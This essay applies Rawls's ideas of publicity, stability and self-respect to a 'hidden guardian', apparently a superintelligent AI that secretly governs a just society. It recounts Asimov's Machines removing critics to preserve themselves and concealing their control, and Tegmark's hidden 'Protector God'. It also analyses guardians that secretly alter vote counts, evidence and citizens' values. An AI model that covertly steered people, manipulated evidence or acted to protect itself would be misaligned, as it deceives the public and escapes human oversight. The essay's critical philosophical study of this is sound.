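# Stability for the right reasons and self-respect in a society guided by a hidden guardian

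## Rawls's well-ordered society and the case of the hidden guardian

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) held that a just society should be stable because its citizens uphold its institutions, knowing the principles behind them and accepting those principles as fair. He also held that citizens' self-respect rests partly on the public knowledge that their institutions treat them as equals. Both claims depend on citizens knowing, at least in outline, what keeps their society stable.

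A hidden guardian is a benevolent agent with decisive power over a society whose members do not know it exists. The obvious modern candidate is a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. If such a guardian kept a just society in order, it is unclear whether the society would still be stable in the way Rawls wanted, or whether its citizens' self-respect would still have the support he described.

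### Two imagined guardians

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", from his 1950 collection *I, Robot*, presents a version of the case. In Deseret News's (2026) retelling, the year is 2052, and supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy and have ended shortages, famine and unemployment. Then small faults appear. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and output at the Almaden mercury mines drops. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists and engineers who resent taking direction from the Machines. He thinks its members are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit the Machines, and he wants to remove those members from every responsible post.

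Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist whom Byerley consults, offers a different explanation. An executive who disobeys a Machine only gives it more data, and its next piece of advice allows for his disobedience. Disobedience therefore can't explain the faults, so the Machines must be producing them deliberately. Each fault removes a member of the Society from his position with as little harm to him as possible. The manager of an iodine plant ends up in a lesser job at a competitor, and an engineer leaves the canal project. The Machines are easing out the people who might destroy them, because losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else.

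Calvin explains the Machines' silence by saying that they may not harm humanity, and that learning they were conducting its future might make people unhappy and "hurt our pride". She also remarks that people take what they are used to for what is good, and would fight a change if they saw it coming. Asimov thus has her give both sparing human pride and avoiding resistance as reasons for hiding. A guardian that hides to spare people's feelings treats the knowledge itself as the injury, whereas one that hides to avoid resistance treats people's judgment as an obstacle.

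Byerley protests that humanity has then lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war had always decided matters. She is partly right, because no society has ever controlled all the conditions of its own survival. But her reply overlooks that the guardian, unlike a drought, singles out the members of an association and ends their careers because of what they believe.

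In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark sketches twelve futures for humanity and AI, one of which has a more thoroughly concealed guardian. Conn (2017) calls it the "Protector God" in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute. This almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI maximizes human happiness, intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" is an AI that also runs society, but everybody knows it does, and most people approve. Unlike the dictator, the protector gives people a feeling of control, which they can have without actually being in control.

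Neither case is strictly a hidden guardian. Asimov's characters consult the Machines every day and only fail to see how much the Machines steer them. In Tegmark's scenario, some people believe the protector exists and others doubt it. The philosophical questions are sharper if nobody suspects there is a guardian, and sharper still if the society it protects is just. Specifying that last condition requires an account of justice.

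### Justice as fairness

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes a society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. People live better together than they would alone, so they share an interest in cooperating. But their interests also conflict, because each person cares how the benefits are divided and prefers a larger share to a smaller one. Principles of justice are a way to settle that conflict by assigning basic rights and duties and fixing the proper division of benefits and burdens. Rawls named his theory "justice as fairness" because its principles are the ones people would agree to in a fair situation.

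In Rawls's later work, people who cooperate follow rules that they publicly recognize and accept as proper guides to their conduct. He contrasted cooperation with activity that a central authority coordinates by issuing orders. The economy in Asimov's story is very well coordinated, but it may not be very cooperative in this sense.

Those who cooperate do so as free and equal citizens. They are equal because each has, to a sufficient degree, the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes a life worth living. Each also has, to a sufficient degree, the capacity for a sense of justice, which is a settled desire to act on principles of justice and to do one's part in just institutions. They are free because, among other things, they can change their aims or their religion without losing any of their rights. Acting from a sense of justice requires the right motive as well as correct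 behavior. A woman who pays her taxes only because she expects an audit complies with a just law, but she would be acting from a sense of justice if she paid because she thought the law fair.

Rawls applies his principles first to what he calls the basic structure of society, which consists of the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, such as the legal protection of free thought, competitive markets, property and the family. Nobody chooses the basic structure they are born into, and it affects them from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* points out that it influences citizens' goals, attitudes and characters as well as their prospects. A guardian able to decide which laws survive, or what children come to value, would influence people about as deeply, though no constitution would mention the guardian.

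Rawls uses a thought experiment, the original position, to find the right principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a fair and impartial point of view for reasoning about justice. Imaginary parties must agree on the principles that will govern their society. They are behind a "veil of ignorance", so they do not know their class, their talents, their intelligence or their view of the good life. Rawls explains that they do know general facts about the world, including the basic principles of human psychology. Each party tries to do well by its own standards and takes no interest in how the others fare, but it cannot tailor the principles to its own position because it does not know what that position will be. A party that might turn out to be poor has no reason to accept a lasting loss merely because other people's gains would make the total larger.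 Rawls therefore expects the parties to reject the utilitarian principle of maximizing overall satisfaction.

The veil of ignorance withholds particular facts from imaginary negotiators so that none of them can press an unfair advantage. Actual citizens live under no such veil, so it is no precedent for a guardian's secrecy. When their institutions satisfy the principles of justice, Rawls writes, citizens can say to one another that they are cooperating on terms to which free and equal persons would agree under fair conditions. No one enters a society voluntarily in the literal sense, but he thinks such a society comes as close to a voluntary scheme as a society can.

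Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them in their final form. The first gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for everyone. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle. The basic liberties take priority over the second principle, so a government may not trade them for economic growth. Fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle.

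The encyclopedia illustrates the difference principle by comparing average lifetime incomes in several imagined economies. Under strict equality, everyone gets 10,000. One unequal economy gives the least advantaged group 30,000, the middle group 90,000 and the most advantaged group 150,000. A second gives them 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 respectively. The difference principle selects the first unequal economy because the least advantaged would get less in any of the others, even though the other two groups would be richer in the second.

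As part of his first principle, Rawls wants the political liberties to have what he calls fair value, meaning that citizens with similar abilities and motivation should have similar chances of holding office and influencing elections, whatever their wealth. Money is the usual threat to fair value. A guardian that could settle elections would pose a stranger problem, because citizens might have equal influence among themselves while all having less than an agent they had never heard of.

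### What everyone knows in a well-ordered society

A society can satisfy the two principles without its members agreeing on them or even realizing it. Rawls wants more. Rawls calls a society well-ordered when it is designed to advance its members' good and when a public conception of justice effectively regulates it. In such a society:

- everyone accepts the same principles of justice;
- everyone knows that the others accept them;
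- the basic institutions generally satisfy those principles;
- people generally know that the institutions do so.

Half of this definition concerns knowledge. Rawls later strengthened the knowledge requirement by saying that people must know everything they would know if they had accepted the principles by public agreement. He also relaxed it slightly, allowing that citizens may have good reason to believe that their institutions are just where they can't be certain. He explicitly added that citizens must have a normally effective sense of justice, so that they mostly do what the principles require.

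Self-interest gives people reason to watch one another, but Rawls thinks a sense of justice that they know they share still makes their association secure. A landlord and a tenant, for example, might disagree about an eviction law. If each knows that the other accepts the same principles, they can argue from a common standpoint, and the loser can still regard the winner as someone who cares about fairness. If each held the same principles privately but assumed the other was bluffing, the law might be identical, but their relationship would be much worse.

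Rawls's definition, however, does not require just institutions to last for any particular reason. In a hypothetical republic that meets all four conditions, citizens accept the two principles and know that their fellow citizens do too. The courts, taxes and elections conform to the principles, and anyone can check this. Unknown to the citizens, an outside agent has twice prevented the republic's collapse. On one reading, the republic is still well-ordered because it has everything the definition mentions. A stricter reader would answer that nobody can know a constitution is just without knowing who holds final power under it, and that the citizens are therefore wrong about their own institutions.

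Which reading is right depends on the publicity condition, Rawls's requirement that the principles of justice, the beliefs that support them and their justification be open to all citizens. This requirement has more than one level. Rawls certainly meant to exclude some forms of concealment. In a footnote he rules out Plato's Noble Lie, the myth that rulers tell citizens about their origins, and leaders' use of a religion they do not believe in to prop up a society that could not otherwise survive. But those devices work by giving citizens a false story to live by, whereas a guardian might never tell them anything.

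Two of Rawls's simplifying assumptions also affect the case. First, he presumes that everyone in a well-ordered society acts justly and does their part. If this were literally true, a guardian would have no plots to foil. But Rawls also thinks some deviations from justice are inevitable, and he expects forces within the society, above all the shared sense of justice, to correct them or keep them within bounds. Second, he treats the society as a closed system, isolated from others. Foreign armies and imported plagues therefore hardly figure in his theory, and a guardian that dealt only with them would be doing a job that no one has in the main part of the theory.

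### Four kinds of guardian

The four kinds of hidden guardian below differ in what they act on. An objection that is decisive against one kind may barely apply to another.

| Guardian | What it does | A concrete case |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | It could intervene but never does. | It watches a close election that it could overturn, and leaves the result alone. |
| Shielding | It removes outside dangers and leaves political life alone. | It destroys a foreign power's engineered virus before anyone releases it. |
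| Correcting | It alters political outcomes, or the evidence citizens have of one another's conduct, when things go wrong. | It restores the true vote count after officials in one province falsify it. |
| Forming | It shapes citizens' beliefs, values and sense of justice. | It arranges which teachers and stories children encounter, so that they grow up caring about fairness. |

What the citizens don't know depends on the kind of guardian. Under an idle guardian, they may be entirely right about how their institutions have survived and unaware only that something could have undone them at any time. Under a shielding guardian, they underestimate the world's dangers but can see one another accurately. Under a correcting guardian, they have a false picture of their politics, because they believe that their officials counted honestly or that their courts caught the fraud, when neither happened.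 Under a forming guardian, they need not have any false beliefs about their institutions or their neighbors, but they don't know how they came to hold their own convictions.

Asimov's Machines are largely correcting guardians, since they rearrange careers and companies to head off a political threat. Tegmark's protector is not idle, but its short description fits several kinds of intervention. Conn describes Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" as interfering only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. This makes it close to a shielding guardian, although the description does not include secrecy. A real guardian could also combine several kinds of intervention. It might begin by stopping viruses, move on to elections, and then decide that better schooling would reduce its need to intervene.

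A benevolent guardian, in the cases that follow, wants what a just citizen would want, which is institutions that satisfy principles of justice and a good life for the people under them. Tegmark's protector instead maximizes happiness, which Rawls's parties would refuse as a basis for society. Calvin is willing to suppose that the best future for humanity might be a caste-ridden one, but a guardian that led people there would be establishing injustice, however contented they were. The guardian is also never discovered, unless otherwise stated. These are large assumptions, because in practice a powerful and secret agent might be mistaken or corrupt, and secrets leak. Those are strong reasons against building such a guardian, but they would apply to any dangerous concentration of power. Setting them aside lets us ask whether anything is wrong with hidden guardianship even when it succeeds.

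### Stability and self-respect under a guardian

Order under a hidden guardian may be only a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it serves that party's ends under the present balance of power. Rawls thought this a poor basis for a just society, since the arrangement may fail when power shifts. He wanted stability for the right reasons, meaning lasting support that comes from citizens' own moral reasons.

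The guardian's society is hard to classify. Its citizens have made no truce with the guardian and do not fear it, and they may sincerely support their institutions. Yet those institutions might fall if the guardian vanished, just as a truce does when one side grows weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, power is legitimate only if citizens can endorse their basic arrangements freely, and not because others dominate them, manipulate them or keep them uninformed. Every hidden guardian keeps citizens uninformed about something, so the question is whether they endorse their arrangements because of what they don't know. Some citizens would still endorse their constitution if they learned about the guardian, which makes it difficult to claim that their endorsement depends on ignorance. Others would withdraw their support once they found out.

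The other question is whether a guardian harms citizens' self-respect if nobody ever finds out. Calvin assumes that the harm comes from knowing about the guardian, so secrecy prevents it. Rawls's account of self-respect gives her some support because it relies on what people publicly recognize about one another. He objected to inequalities of status partly because people of lower status come to be seen as inferior, both by others and by themselves. A hidden guardian doesn't cause anyone to be seen that way. But self-respect may also depend on whether a person's sense of her own standing is true, in which case secrecy would hide the harm without preventing it.

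One case in Asimov's story fits neither view neatly. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer on the Mexican canal, resigned after a cave-in that everyone blamed on his calculations. He insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. Nobody believed him, and he lost his good name as well as his position. If Calvin is right about what the Machines were doing, Villafranca was probably telling the truth and the error was not his.

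## What publicity requires, and which forms of concealment break it

Everyone who blamed Villafranca for the cave-in believed something false about one engineer. Citizens of any society hold many such false beliefs, and Rawls never made justice depend on correcting them all. His publicity condition is narrower, so whether a hidden guardian breaks it depends on what the guardian conceals.

### Three levels of publicity

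Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, distinguishes three levels of publicity that a well-ordered society may achieve:

- **Principles.** Citizens mutually recognize the principles of justice, and they know or reasonably believe that their basic institutions actually satisfy them.
- **General beliefs.** Citizens mutually recognize the general facts that lead the parties in the original position to select those principles. These are roughly what average, reasonable people believe about their institutions and how they work.
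- **Full justification.** Citizens can know the complete case for justice as fairness as well as the philosopher who is working it out.

Rawls concedes that few people will think through the full justification. He asks only that it be available in the public culture for anyone who wants it. In a footnote, he admits to the fantasy that people in such a society know of books like his own. A society that achieves all three levels of publicity meets what he calls the full publicity condition.

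Rawls had already drawn these distinctions in his 1980 lectures on Kantian constructivism. *Rawls on Freedom and Equality* (2013), a commentary on the second lecture, explains that the general beliefs of a modern democracy include the methods of science and its settled findings. Claims that belong to a controversial religion or philosophy do not count, even if they are true. The parties therefore agree on rules of evidence along with principles of justice. Without such rules, citizens who accepted the same principles could not settle whether a particular tax or court satisfied them.

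### Knowing what others know

In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Rawls requires that each citizen know the rules, know that the others know them, know that the others know he knows, "and so on". The encyclopedia calls this mutual knowledge. General knowledge is weaker, because each person knows something but may not know whether anyone else does.

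An arrangement can survive everyone knowing a fact about it, yet collapse once everyone learns that the others know it too. Imagine a town that forbids households to dump waste in the river but has never hired an inspector. Every household has found this out, but each assumes that its neighbors still think there is an inspector. Each household therefore expects the others to comply, and complies itself because it thinks that is only fair. Then the mayor mentions at a public meeting that there is no inspector. The households already knew this, but now they learn that their neighbors know it too, and the dumping may begin.

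According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principles of justice can't depend for their success on some citizens being ignorant of the principles or of what other citizens know. Rawls excludes even a conception of justice that everybody follows and that works well, if it works only as long as it isn't widely known that everybody follows it. The parties in the original position judge principles by the effects they would have as generally recognized standards, so they would reject a principle that would fail once people recognized it.

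The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that secrecy could make an action right that would otherwise be wrong, and that people should keep this opinion itself fairly secret. He compared lying with celibacy, since both would be disastrous if everyone practiced them. Society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible, because the announcement does not weaken the ordinary desire to marry. But if it announced that lying was permissible whenever people liked, the feeling against lying would decay. A utilitarian who believes that some lies are justified therefore has a reason not to say so in public.

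Utilitarians have also argued that the full truth about morality may be too complicated for most people, who might do better to know their duties without the reasons behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls bases his answer on his conception of citizens as free and equal persons capable of governing themselves. Such persons should be able to understand the basis of their social relations and reason from it. This answer will not persuade someone who rejects that conception, and Rawls does not claim that publicity follows from efficiency alone.

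A correcting guardian could defend its secrecy with Sidgwick's argument about lying. If citizens knew that something restored the true vote count whenever officials falsified it, they might stop watching the ballot boxes, which would lead to more fraud. But the guardian hides itself, whereas Sidgwick proposed to hide a moral doctrine. The citizens know and share the principles the guardian acts on.

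### Noble lies and false consciousness

Rawls objects to Plato's Noble Lie and the Grand Inquisitor because each substitutes a false doctrine for a justification. He writes that the parties consent to principles in the light of true general beliefs about human beings and their place in society. They do not need theological or metaphysical doctrines, or another world that makes up for the inequalities of this one. Conceptions of justice must be supported by "the conditions of our life as we know it or not at all". Rawls presents his objection as a consequence of this claim, in a footnote that begins "It follows that".

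Plato's citizens are told that the god who made them mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. A farmer who stops believing the story loses his reason for accepting his rank. Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal in *The Brothers Karamazov*, governs through a religion he no longer believes in, because he thinks ordinary people are happier without freedom. The citizens of a guardian's republic are better off than Plato's farmer, because they accept the two principles for the reasons Rawls gives, which are not fictions. But the Inquisitor's subjects have one advantage over them, which is that they know he rules them. The footnote therefore does not settle the guardian's case.

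Rawls's remarks on ideology cover more than lies, because people can be under an ideology without anyone having lied to them. He hopes that a society with full publicity would be free of ideology, in Marx's sense of false consciousness, but adds that full publicity cannot guarantee this. Following Marx, he distinguishes illusions from delusions. People under an illusion take the capitalist market at face value and miss the exploitation beneath its surface. People under a delusion accept false beliefs, or inhuman values, because without them they could not play their part in society and its institutions could not work properly.

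Under a correcting guardian, the belief that "our officials count honestly" looks like an illusion, because orderly elections conceal how the order comes about, even if nobody is exploiting anybody. It may also be a delusion. If citizens would lose all trust in elections on learning how often officials had cheated, the institution depends on their false belief. Rawls expects just institutions to reduce the need for such beliefs, but a republic whose citizens must overestimate one another still needs them. Citizens under an idle guardian have no comparable false belief.

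Rawls's remedy for ideology is freedom of thought and conscience, since he thinks rational inquiry tends over time, if anything does, to expose illusions and delusions. This makes a permanent secret awkward for a benevolent guardian. A statistician studying provincial election returns might notice that suspicious totals keep turning into plausible ones overnight. If the guardian lets her work continue, it risks discovery, but if it tampers with her data, it goes beyond protecting elections and defeats the free inquiry that Rawls relied on to correct a society's errors about itself.

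Even if it left her alone, she might not convince anyone, because public argument allows only evidence that meets common standards. Until she had proof, her fellow citizens would be right to treat her suspicion as a private conviction, like a religious belief, even though it was true.

### Knowing what has shaped you

Rawls gave a further reason for full publicity in the 1980 lecture. The basic structure shapes people's characters and aims, so the fundamental terms of cooperation should be open to them. In the words of *Rawls on Freedom and Equality*, publicity puts free and equal persons "in a position to accept the background social influences" that form their conception of themselves. Rawls later called this the educational role of a public conception of justice. People who grow up in a well-ordered society get their idea of what a citizen is largely from its public culture.

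Nobody can avoid being influenced in this way. But a woman who learned at school that she is the equal of any official can later ask why the school taught her that. She can read the arguments, look at the history of the curriculum, and decide whether she still agrees. If she does, she accepts the influence knowingly.

Rawls writes that young children cannot assess what their parents tell them to do and lack even the concept of justification, but he still allows parents to shape their children's values. He says that children learn best from parents who explain their rules as far as the child can follow and make the underlying principles explicit as time goes on, and he calls the resulting obedience temporary.

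A forming guardian that chooses the teachers and stories children encounter might instill the same values good parents would, but it never explains itself to them. A woman raised this way can examine her belief in fairness and find excellent arguments for it, yet she can't discover that the guardian arranged for her to hold it.

Rawls is concerned with the basic structure, which influences everyone and which citizens can reform when they dislike its effects. A forming guardian has an equally wide influence, but citizens have no means of reforming it. The objection that most people don't know what formed them anyway is true, but it doesn't address this concern. A grandmother's remark or a film seen at the right age may have done more to form someone than any school, but neither influences everyone.

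### Is the guardian only a fact?

The best defence of concealment is to accept all of Rawls's exclusions and argue that none of them covers the guardian. On this view, publicity applies to principles, and the guardian's existence is only a fact. Citizens know their principles, know that others accept them, and can read the whole justification in a library. They do not know about one particular agent, just as they do not know the names of undercover police officers. Rawls's wording gives this defence some support, because his level of general beliefs concerns general facts, and the parties behind the veil of ignorance know hardly any particular facts about their society.

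Immanuel Kant's older test of publicity also leaves room for secrets. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule on which the agent acts, is incompatible with publicity. Because the test applies to the rule, a secret act can pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who plan a surprise operation against a local mafia. They cannot announce the date, but that hardly makes the raid unjust. According to the encyclopedia, there is also nothing wrong with a general policy that lets officials refuse even to confirm that a document exists, so long as the public can discuss the grounds for refusal and procedural checks are in place.

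These examples support the guardian less than they seem to, because the citizens in them know the rule that permits secrecy, can argue about it, and have authorized particular officials to use it. A parliament could likewise pass a law setting up a protective body with secret operations. Citizens would then know that they had a protector, but not what it was doing. A guardian that hides its own existence has no such authorization, and citizens can't debate the limits of its power because they don't know it exists.

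The defence also conflicts with Rawls's requirement that citizens hold their general beliefs for good reasons. One of those beliefs is that just institutions tend to produce people who support them, so that a just society can correct its own lapses. Citizens might cite their republic's century of clean elections as evidence. If the guardian repaired twenty of those elections, the century is poor evidence for the general belief, and hiding this particular fact leaves citizens relying on that record. The belief may still be true, but they would hold it for a bad reason and use it to argue that their principles are practicable.

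This damage varies with what the guardian does. An idle guardian leaves the historical record unchanged. A shielding guardian misleads citizens only about outside dangers. That mistake could do practical harm, for instance if they closed their disease laboratories because no epidemic ever came, but it has little bearing on their reasons for accepting the two principles, which Rawls works out for a closed society under reasonably favorable conditions.

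A defender could answer, perhaps correctly, that the parties in the original position would choose the same principles even if they knew that a benevolent guardian existed. But because the parties care about political liberty, they would have good reason to ask whether those principles applied to an agent able to overrule any vote, and citizens who do not know about the guardian cannot ask this.

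### Whether citizens know that their institutions are just

The claim that a guardian is only a fact is hardest to defend at Rawls's level of principles, because that level includes facts. Citizens must know or reasonably believe that their institutions satisfy the principles. Much then depends on whether the guardian counts as one of those institutions. If it does, the republic contains a position of supreme power that no citizen can seek, fill by election or abolish. The citizens are then wrong to think that they share political power as equals, and even an idle guardian breaks the publicity condition. If the guardian is instead an outside force, like a drought or a neighboring empire, the citizens may be right about all their institutions.

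The second reading seems more natural for a guardian that never acts, since such a guardian is not obviously part of a society's basic structure. It seems strained for one that regularly decides who takes office, because its interventions are then part of how the society fills its offices, whatever the constitution provides.

The allowance for reasonable belief gives a correcting guardian a partial defense, since citizens who see tidy returns and honest-looking ledgers do reasonably believe that their officials counted the votes. But the allowance suits ordinary uncertainty better than it suits altered evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can verify compliance with a duty not to litter without following every citizen around, since they can tell how far people in general comply. If a guardian secretly cleared the streets every night, people would reasonably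 but falsely infer that their neighbors were considerate. Ordinary uncertainty shrinks as people look more carefully, but these citizens could inspect the streets every morning for years and only grow more confident in their false belief.

How often the guardian acts also matters. If it has corrected one tampered vote count in fifty years, the citizens' belief that their elections are honest is nearly true. If it corrects most counts, the right people hold office, but the electoral system is corrupt and the citizens falsely believe it is sound.

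The table gives the result for each kind of guardian.

| Guardian | Principles, and institutions known to satisfy them | General beliefs held for good reasons | Full justification available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Met, unless its unused power counts as part of the constitution | Met, since the society's record is genuine evidence | Met |
| Shielding | Met, unless its power counts as part of the constitution | Mostly met, though citizens underestimate outside dangers | Met |
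| Correcting | Broken if it acts often or alters evidence, nearly met if it acts once in decades | Broken, because citizens credit their institutions with the guardian's repairs | Available, but citizens cannot check whether just institutions last unaided |
| Forming | Met, since citizens share the principles and can judge their institutions correctly | Broken for beliefs about how people come to care about justice | Available, but citizens cannot trace the convictions it starts from |

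The entry on full justification under a forming guardian depends on how Rawls builds and tests his theory. He starts from ideas already in the public culture, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal, and tests the theory against convictions that people still hold after reflection. If a guardian planted those ideas and convictions, even citizens who test the theory carefully are comparing one part of the guardian's work with another. The convictions may still be correct, but their agreement with the theory gives citizens less assurance than they think.

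### Does justice need publicity?

A guardian's society could fail the publicity condition and still be just if justice does not require publicity. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's view of justice challenges the condition. He argued that a just society needs an egalitarian ethos as well as just laws. In his view, citizens should consider the least advantaged when they choose their work, though they may give some weight to their own interests and ask for more pay if the work is especially burdensome. A surgeon who could hold out for double her salary would usually have a duty not to.

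Andrew Williams objected that nobody could tell whether the surgeon was doing her duty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, others would need to know which of the jobs open to her would help the worst off most, and whether her own interests or the burdens of the work excused her from taking it. Williams concluded that the ethos cannot supply a public standard by which citizens justify and criticize one another's conduct, and he took this as a reason to reject it as a requirement of justice.

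Someone who sides with Cohen can reply that justice may be hard to see. A father can favor one of his children in ways that no one could prove, and the favoritism is still unfair. Publicity might then be a sensible test for laws, and good for a society, without being part of what makes the society just. If so, a correcting guardian's republic could be perfectly just, and any complaint about the secrecy would have to appeal to some value other than justice.

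A guardian would also change the dispute between Cohen and Williams. It could know every job open to the surgeon and exactly how much each would benefit the poor, facts that Williams thinks are out of reach. The ethos would still not be public, because Rawls and Williams want a standard that citizens can apply to one another, and citizens could not do this if only a hidden guardian could assess their conduct.

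The encyclopedia reports three arguments for publicity, based on stability, political autonomy and civic friendship. The first is that people are more likely to support principles they can see at work, which makes a just society more stable. A guardian that keeps the society stable by other means weakens this argument, so the case against concealment has to rely on the other two.

Citizens have political autonomy when they freely identify with the constraints they live under, because they understand and endorse the justification. Suppose that a parliamentary majority votes to take the franchise away from a minority, and the guardian alters the tally so that the bill fails. A constitutional court that struck the bill down would have protected the same people, but it would also have published its reasons, and the majority could have read them, attacked them or been persuaded by them. The guardian's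 citizens can't endorse the limit on their legislature because they don't know it exists, even if most of them would gladly do so if they knew.

Critics doubt that political autonomy is worth so much. The encyclopedia cites Joseph Raz and Steven Wall for this objection, which they direct at a related doctrine in which Rawls asks citizens to justify political power only with reasons that all of them can be expected to accept. The critics argue that unless citizens' interest in political autonomy is very important, it is hard to see why they should give up sound reasons that others reject.

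The objection also applies to the guardian. The minority in the example kept its vote, and most of its members would surely choose a secret rescue over an open injustice. That preference shows only that autonomy can matter less than the right to vote, not that a secret rescue is as good as a public one. A guardian powerful enough to change the vote count could presumably have helped openly.

The argument from civic friendship rests on Rawls's view that people who knowingly maintain just institutions share a good that none of them could enjoy alone. He compared them to members of an orchestra who take pride in a fine performance. According to the encyclopedia, players lose this good if they cannot hear their own or one another's contributions. A correcting guardian is like a hidden engineer who replaces every wrong note before anyone hears it. The audience hears the piece as written, and the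 players are proud of a performance they did not give. A shielding guardian is more like someone who keeps the roof of the hall from falling in while the players make the music themselves.

Critics of public reason reply that citizens can have civic friendship in other ways, and that it may not be valuable enough to justify strict demands. The first reply has some force here. People who help each other through floods and illness are still real friends even if they are wrong about who counted the votes. But the friendship Rawls had in mind consists in upholding justice together, and citizens under a correcting guardian do less of this than they believe.

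## How a just society keeps itself stable, and what secret support changes

Citizens who do less to uphold justice than they believe may also overestimate how long their institutions would last without help. Whether they do depends on what stability means. Rawls defines a system as being in equilibrium when its state will persist as long as no outside force disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if a disturbance sets off forces within the system that bring it back, and unstable if they carry it further away. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, whereas one balanced on an upturned bowl rolls off.

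No society could recover from every possible shock, so Rawls asks only for practical stability. Normal disturbances should produce forces strong enough to restore the equilibrium after a reasonable time, or at least to keep the society close to it. A society can change its voting system or nationalize its railways and still be stable, provided that its institutions remain roughly just and its citizens keep the sense of justice that maintains them.

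Rawls treats a society as a closed system, so a guardian that rescues it from outside does not contribute to its stability. A defender of the guardian could count it as part of the system, which might then recover from almost anything. But Rawls measures stability partly by citizens' moral conduct, and if the guardian did all the correcting, institutions would stay just no matter how badly citizens behaved.

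### How a sense of justice grows

People must acquire a sense of justice before it can repair anything. Rawls explains how they acquire it through three psychological laws, all based on reciprocity, the tendency to answer in kind. Children come to love parents who plainly love them. As they grow up and join shared activities, they come to like and trust people who evidently mean to do their part. Finally, when they see that just institutions have benefited them and the people they care about, they begin to want to uphold those institutions, even for the sake of strangers.

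Each law strengthens the others. Someone with a firm sense of justice is more reliable, which makes her associates trust her more, and parents who are confident of their own worth are more likely to show their children that they care. Rawls concludes that a society with a public sense of justice is inherently stable, meaning that the forces keeping it stable grow over time, up to some limit. He doubts that a utilitarian society would do as well. It would be surprising if accepting losses because the rich gain more made the poor feel friendly toward the rich.

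People reciprocate based on what they can see of one another's intentions, so secret help can mislead them. For example, a farmer might belong to an irrigation cooperative that has never run short of water. He trusts his neighbors to take only their share, but half of them take extra at night, and a guardian refills the reservoir before morning. Like the citizens whose streets a guardian cleared every night, he credits his neighbors with a virtue many of them lack.

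A defender could reply that the farmer's mistake may do some good. His children will grow up among people who seem fair, and by Rawls's laws they may become fair themselves. In time, the cooperative might no longer need the guardian. This could happen, but the neighbors who take extra water have also learned that they can do so without consequence to themselves, and their own children may notice this.

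### Free riders and doubters

Rawls identifies two threats to a just arrangement. One is self-interest. A citizen enjoys the same protection from invasion whether or not she pays her taxes, and her payment makes almost no difference to the army, so she is tempted to keep the money. The general form of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. In Rawls's version, a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the other does, each prisoner does better by confessing, so both confess and serve five years instead of one.

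The other threat is mistrust, which can undo an arrangement even if nobody is selfish. Fair-minded people are willing to do their part when they believe that enough others will do theirs, but few are willing to be taken advantage of. In Rawls's example, two countries might both prefer peace, yet neither dares to disarm first because it would be in danger if the other did not follow. Rawls calls the task of overcoming such fears the assurance problem. A citizen has assurance when she has good reason to be confident, and is confident, that enough others will also comply.

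A hidden guardian might reduce either threat, by stopping free riders one by one or by reassuring citizens who would comply if they trusted one another. These are very different, because the second relies on a willingness to comply that the citizens already have.

### Hobbes's sovereign has to be visible

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people needed a sovereign with overwhelming power to keep them at peace. Rawls treats this sovereign as a mechanism added to a system of cooperation that would be unstable without it. Penalties deal with self-interest by making cheating not worthwhile. They also deal with mistrust, because everyone knows about them and so nobody has much reason to suspect that others are cheating. Rawls doubts that a purely voluntary income tax would work even in a just society. He expects penalties there to be mild and perhaps never used, because their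 main purpose is to let citizens trust one another.

In section 76 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls attributes the sovereign's steadying effect to "the general belief in the sovereign's efficacy". The town without a river inspector stayed orderly as long as households thought their neighbors believed there was one. A hidden guardian has real power, but it deters nobody because people don't fear a penalty they have never heard of. Nor can a citizen reason that her neighbor will pay his taxes because the guardian would catch him if he didn't. A hidden guardian therefore can't stabilize a society the way Hobbes's sovereign does.

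A hidden guardian can still prevent or undo breaches one at a time, though this is far more work than frightening people in advance. It can also alter the evidence by which citizens judge one another, so that they have the confidence a visible sovereign would have given them but attribute it to their neighbors' good character. Rawls writes that friendship, mutual trust and public knowledge of a shared sense of justice can remove both threats without a sovereign. Citizens under a correcting guardian would think they lived in such a society.

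According to Rawls, people choosing a system of penalties must compare the liberty they would lose through instability with the cost of running the system and the danger that it will wrongly interfere with someone's freedom. Citizens can't make this comparison for a hidden guardian, nor can they debate the limits of its power.

### Inherent and imposed stability

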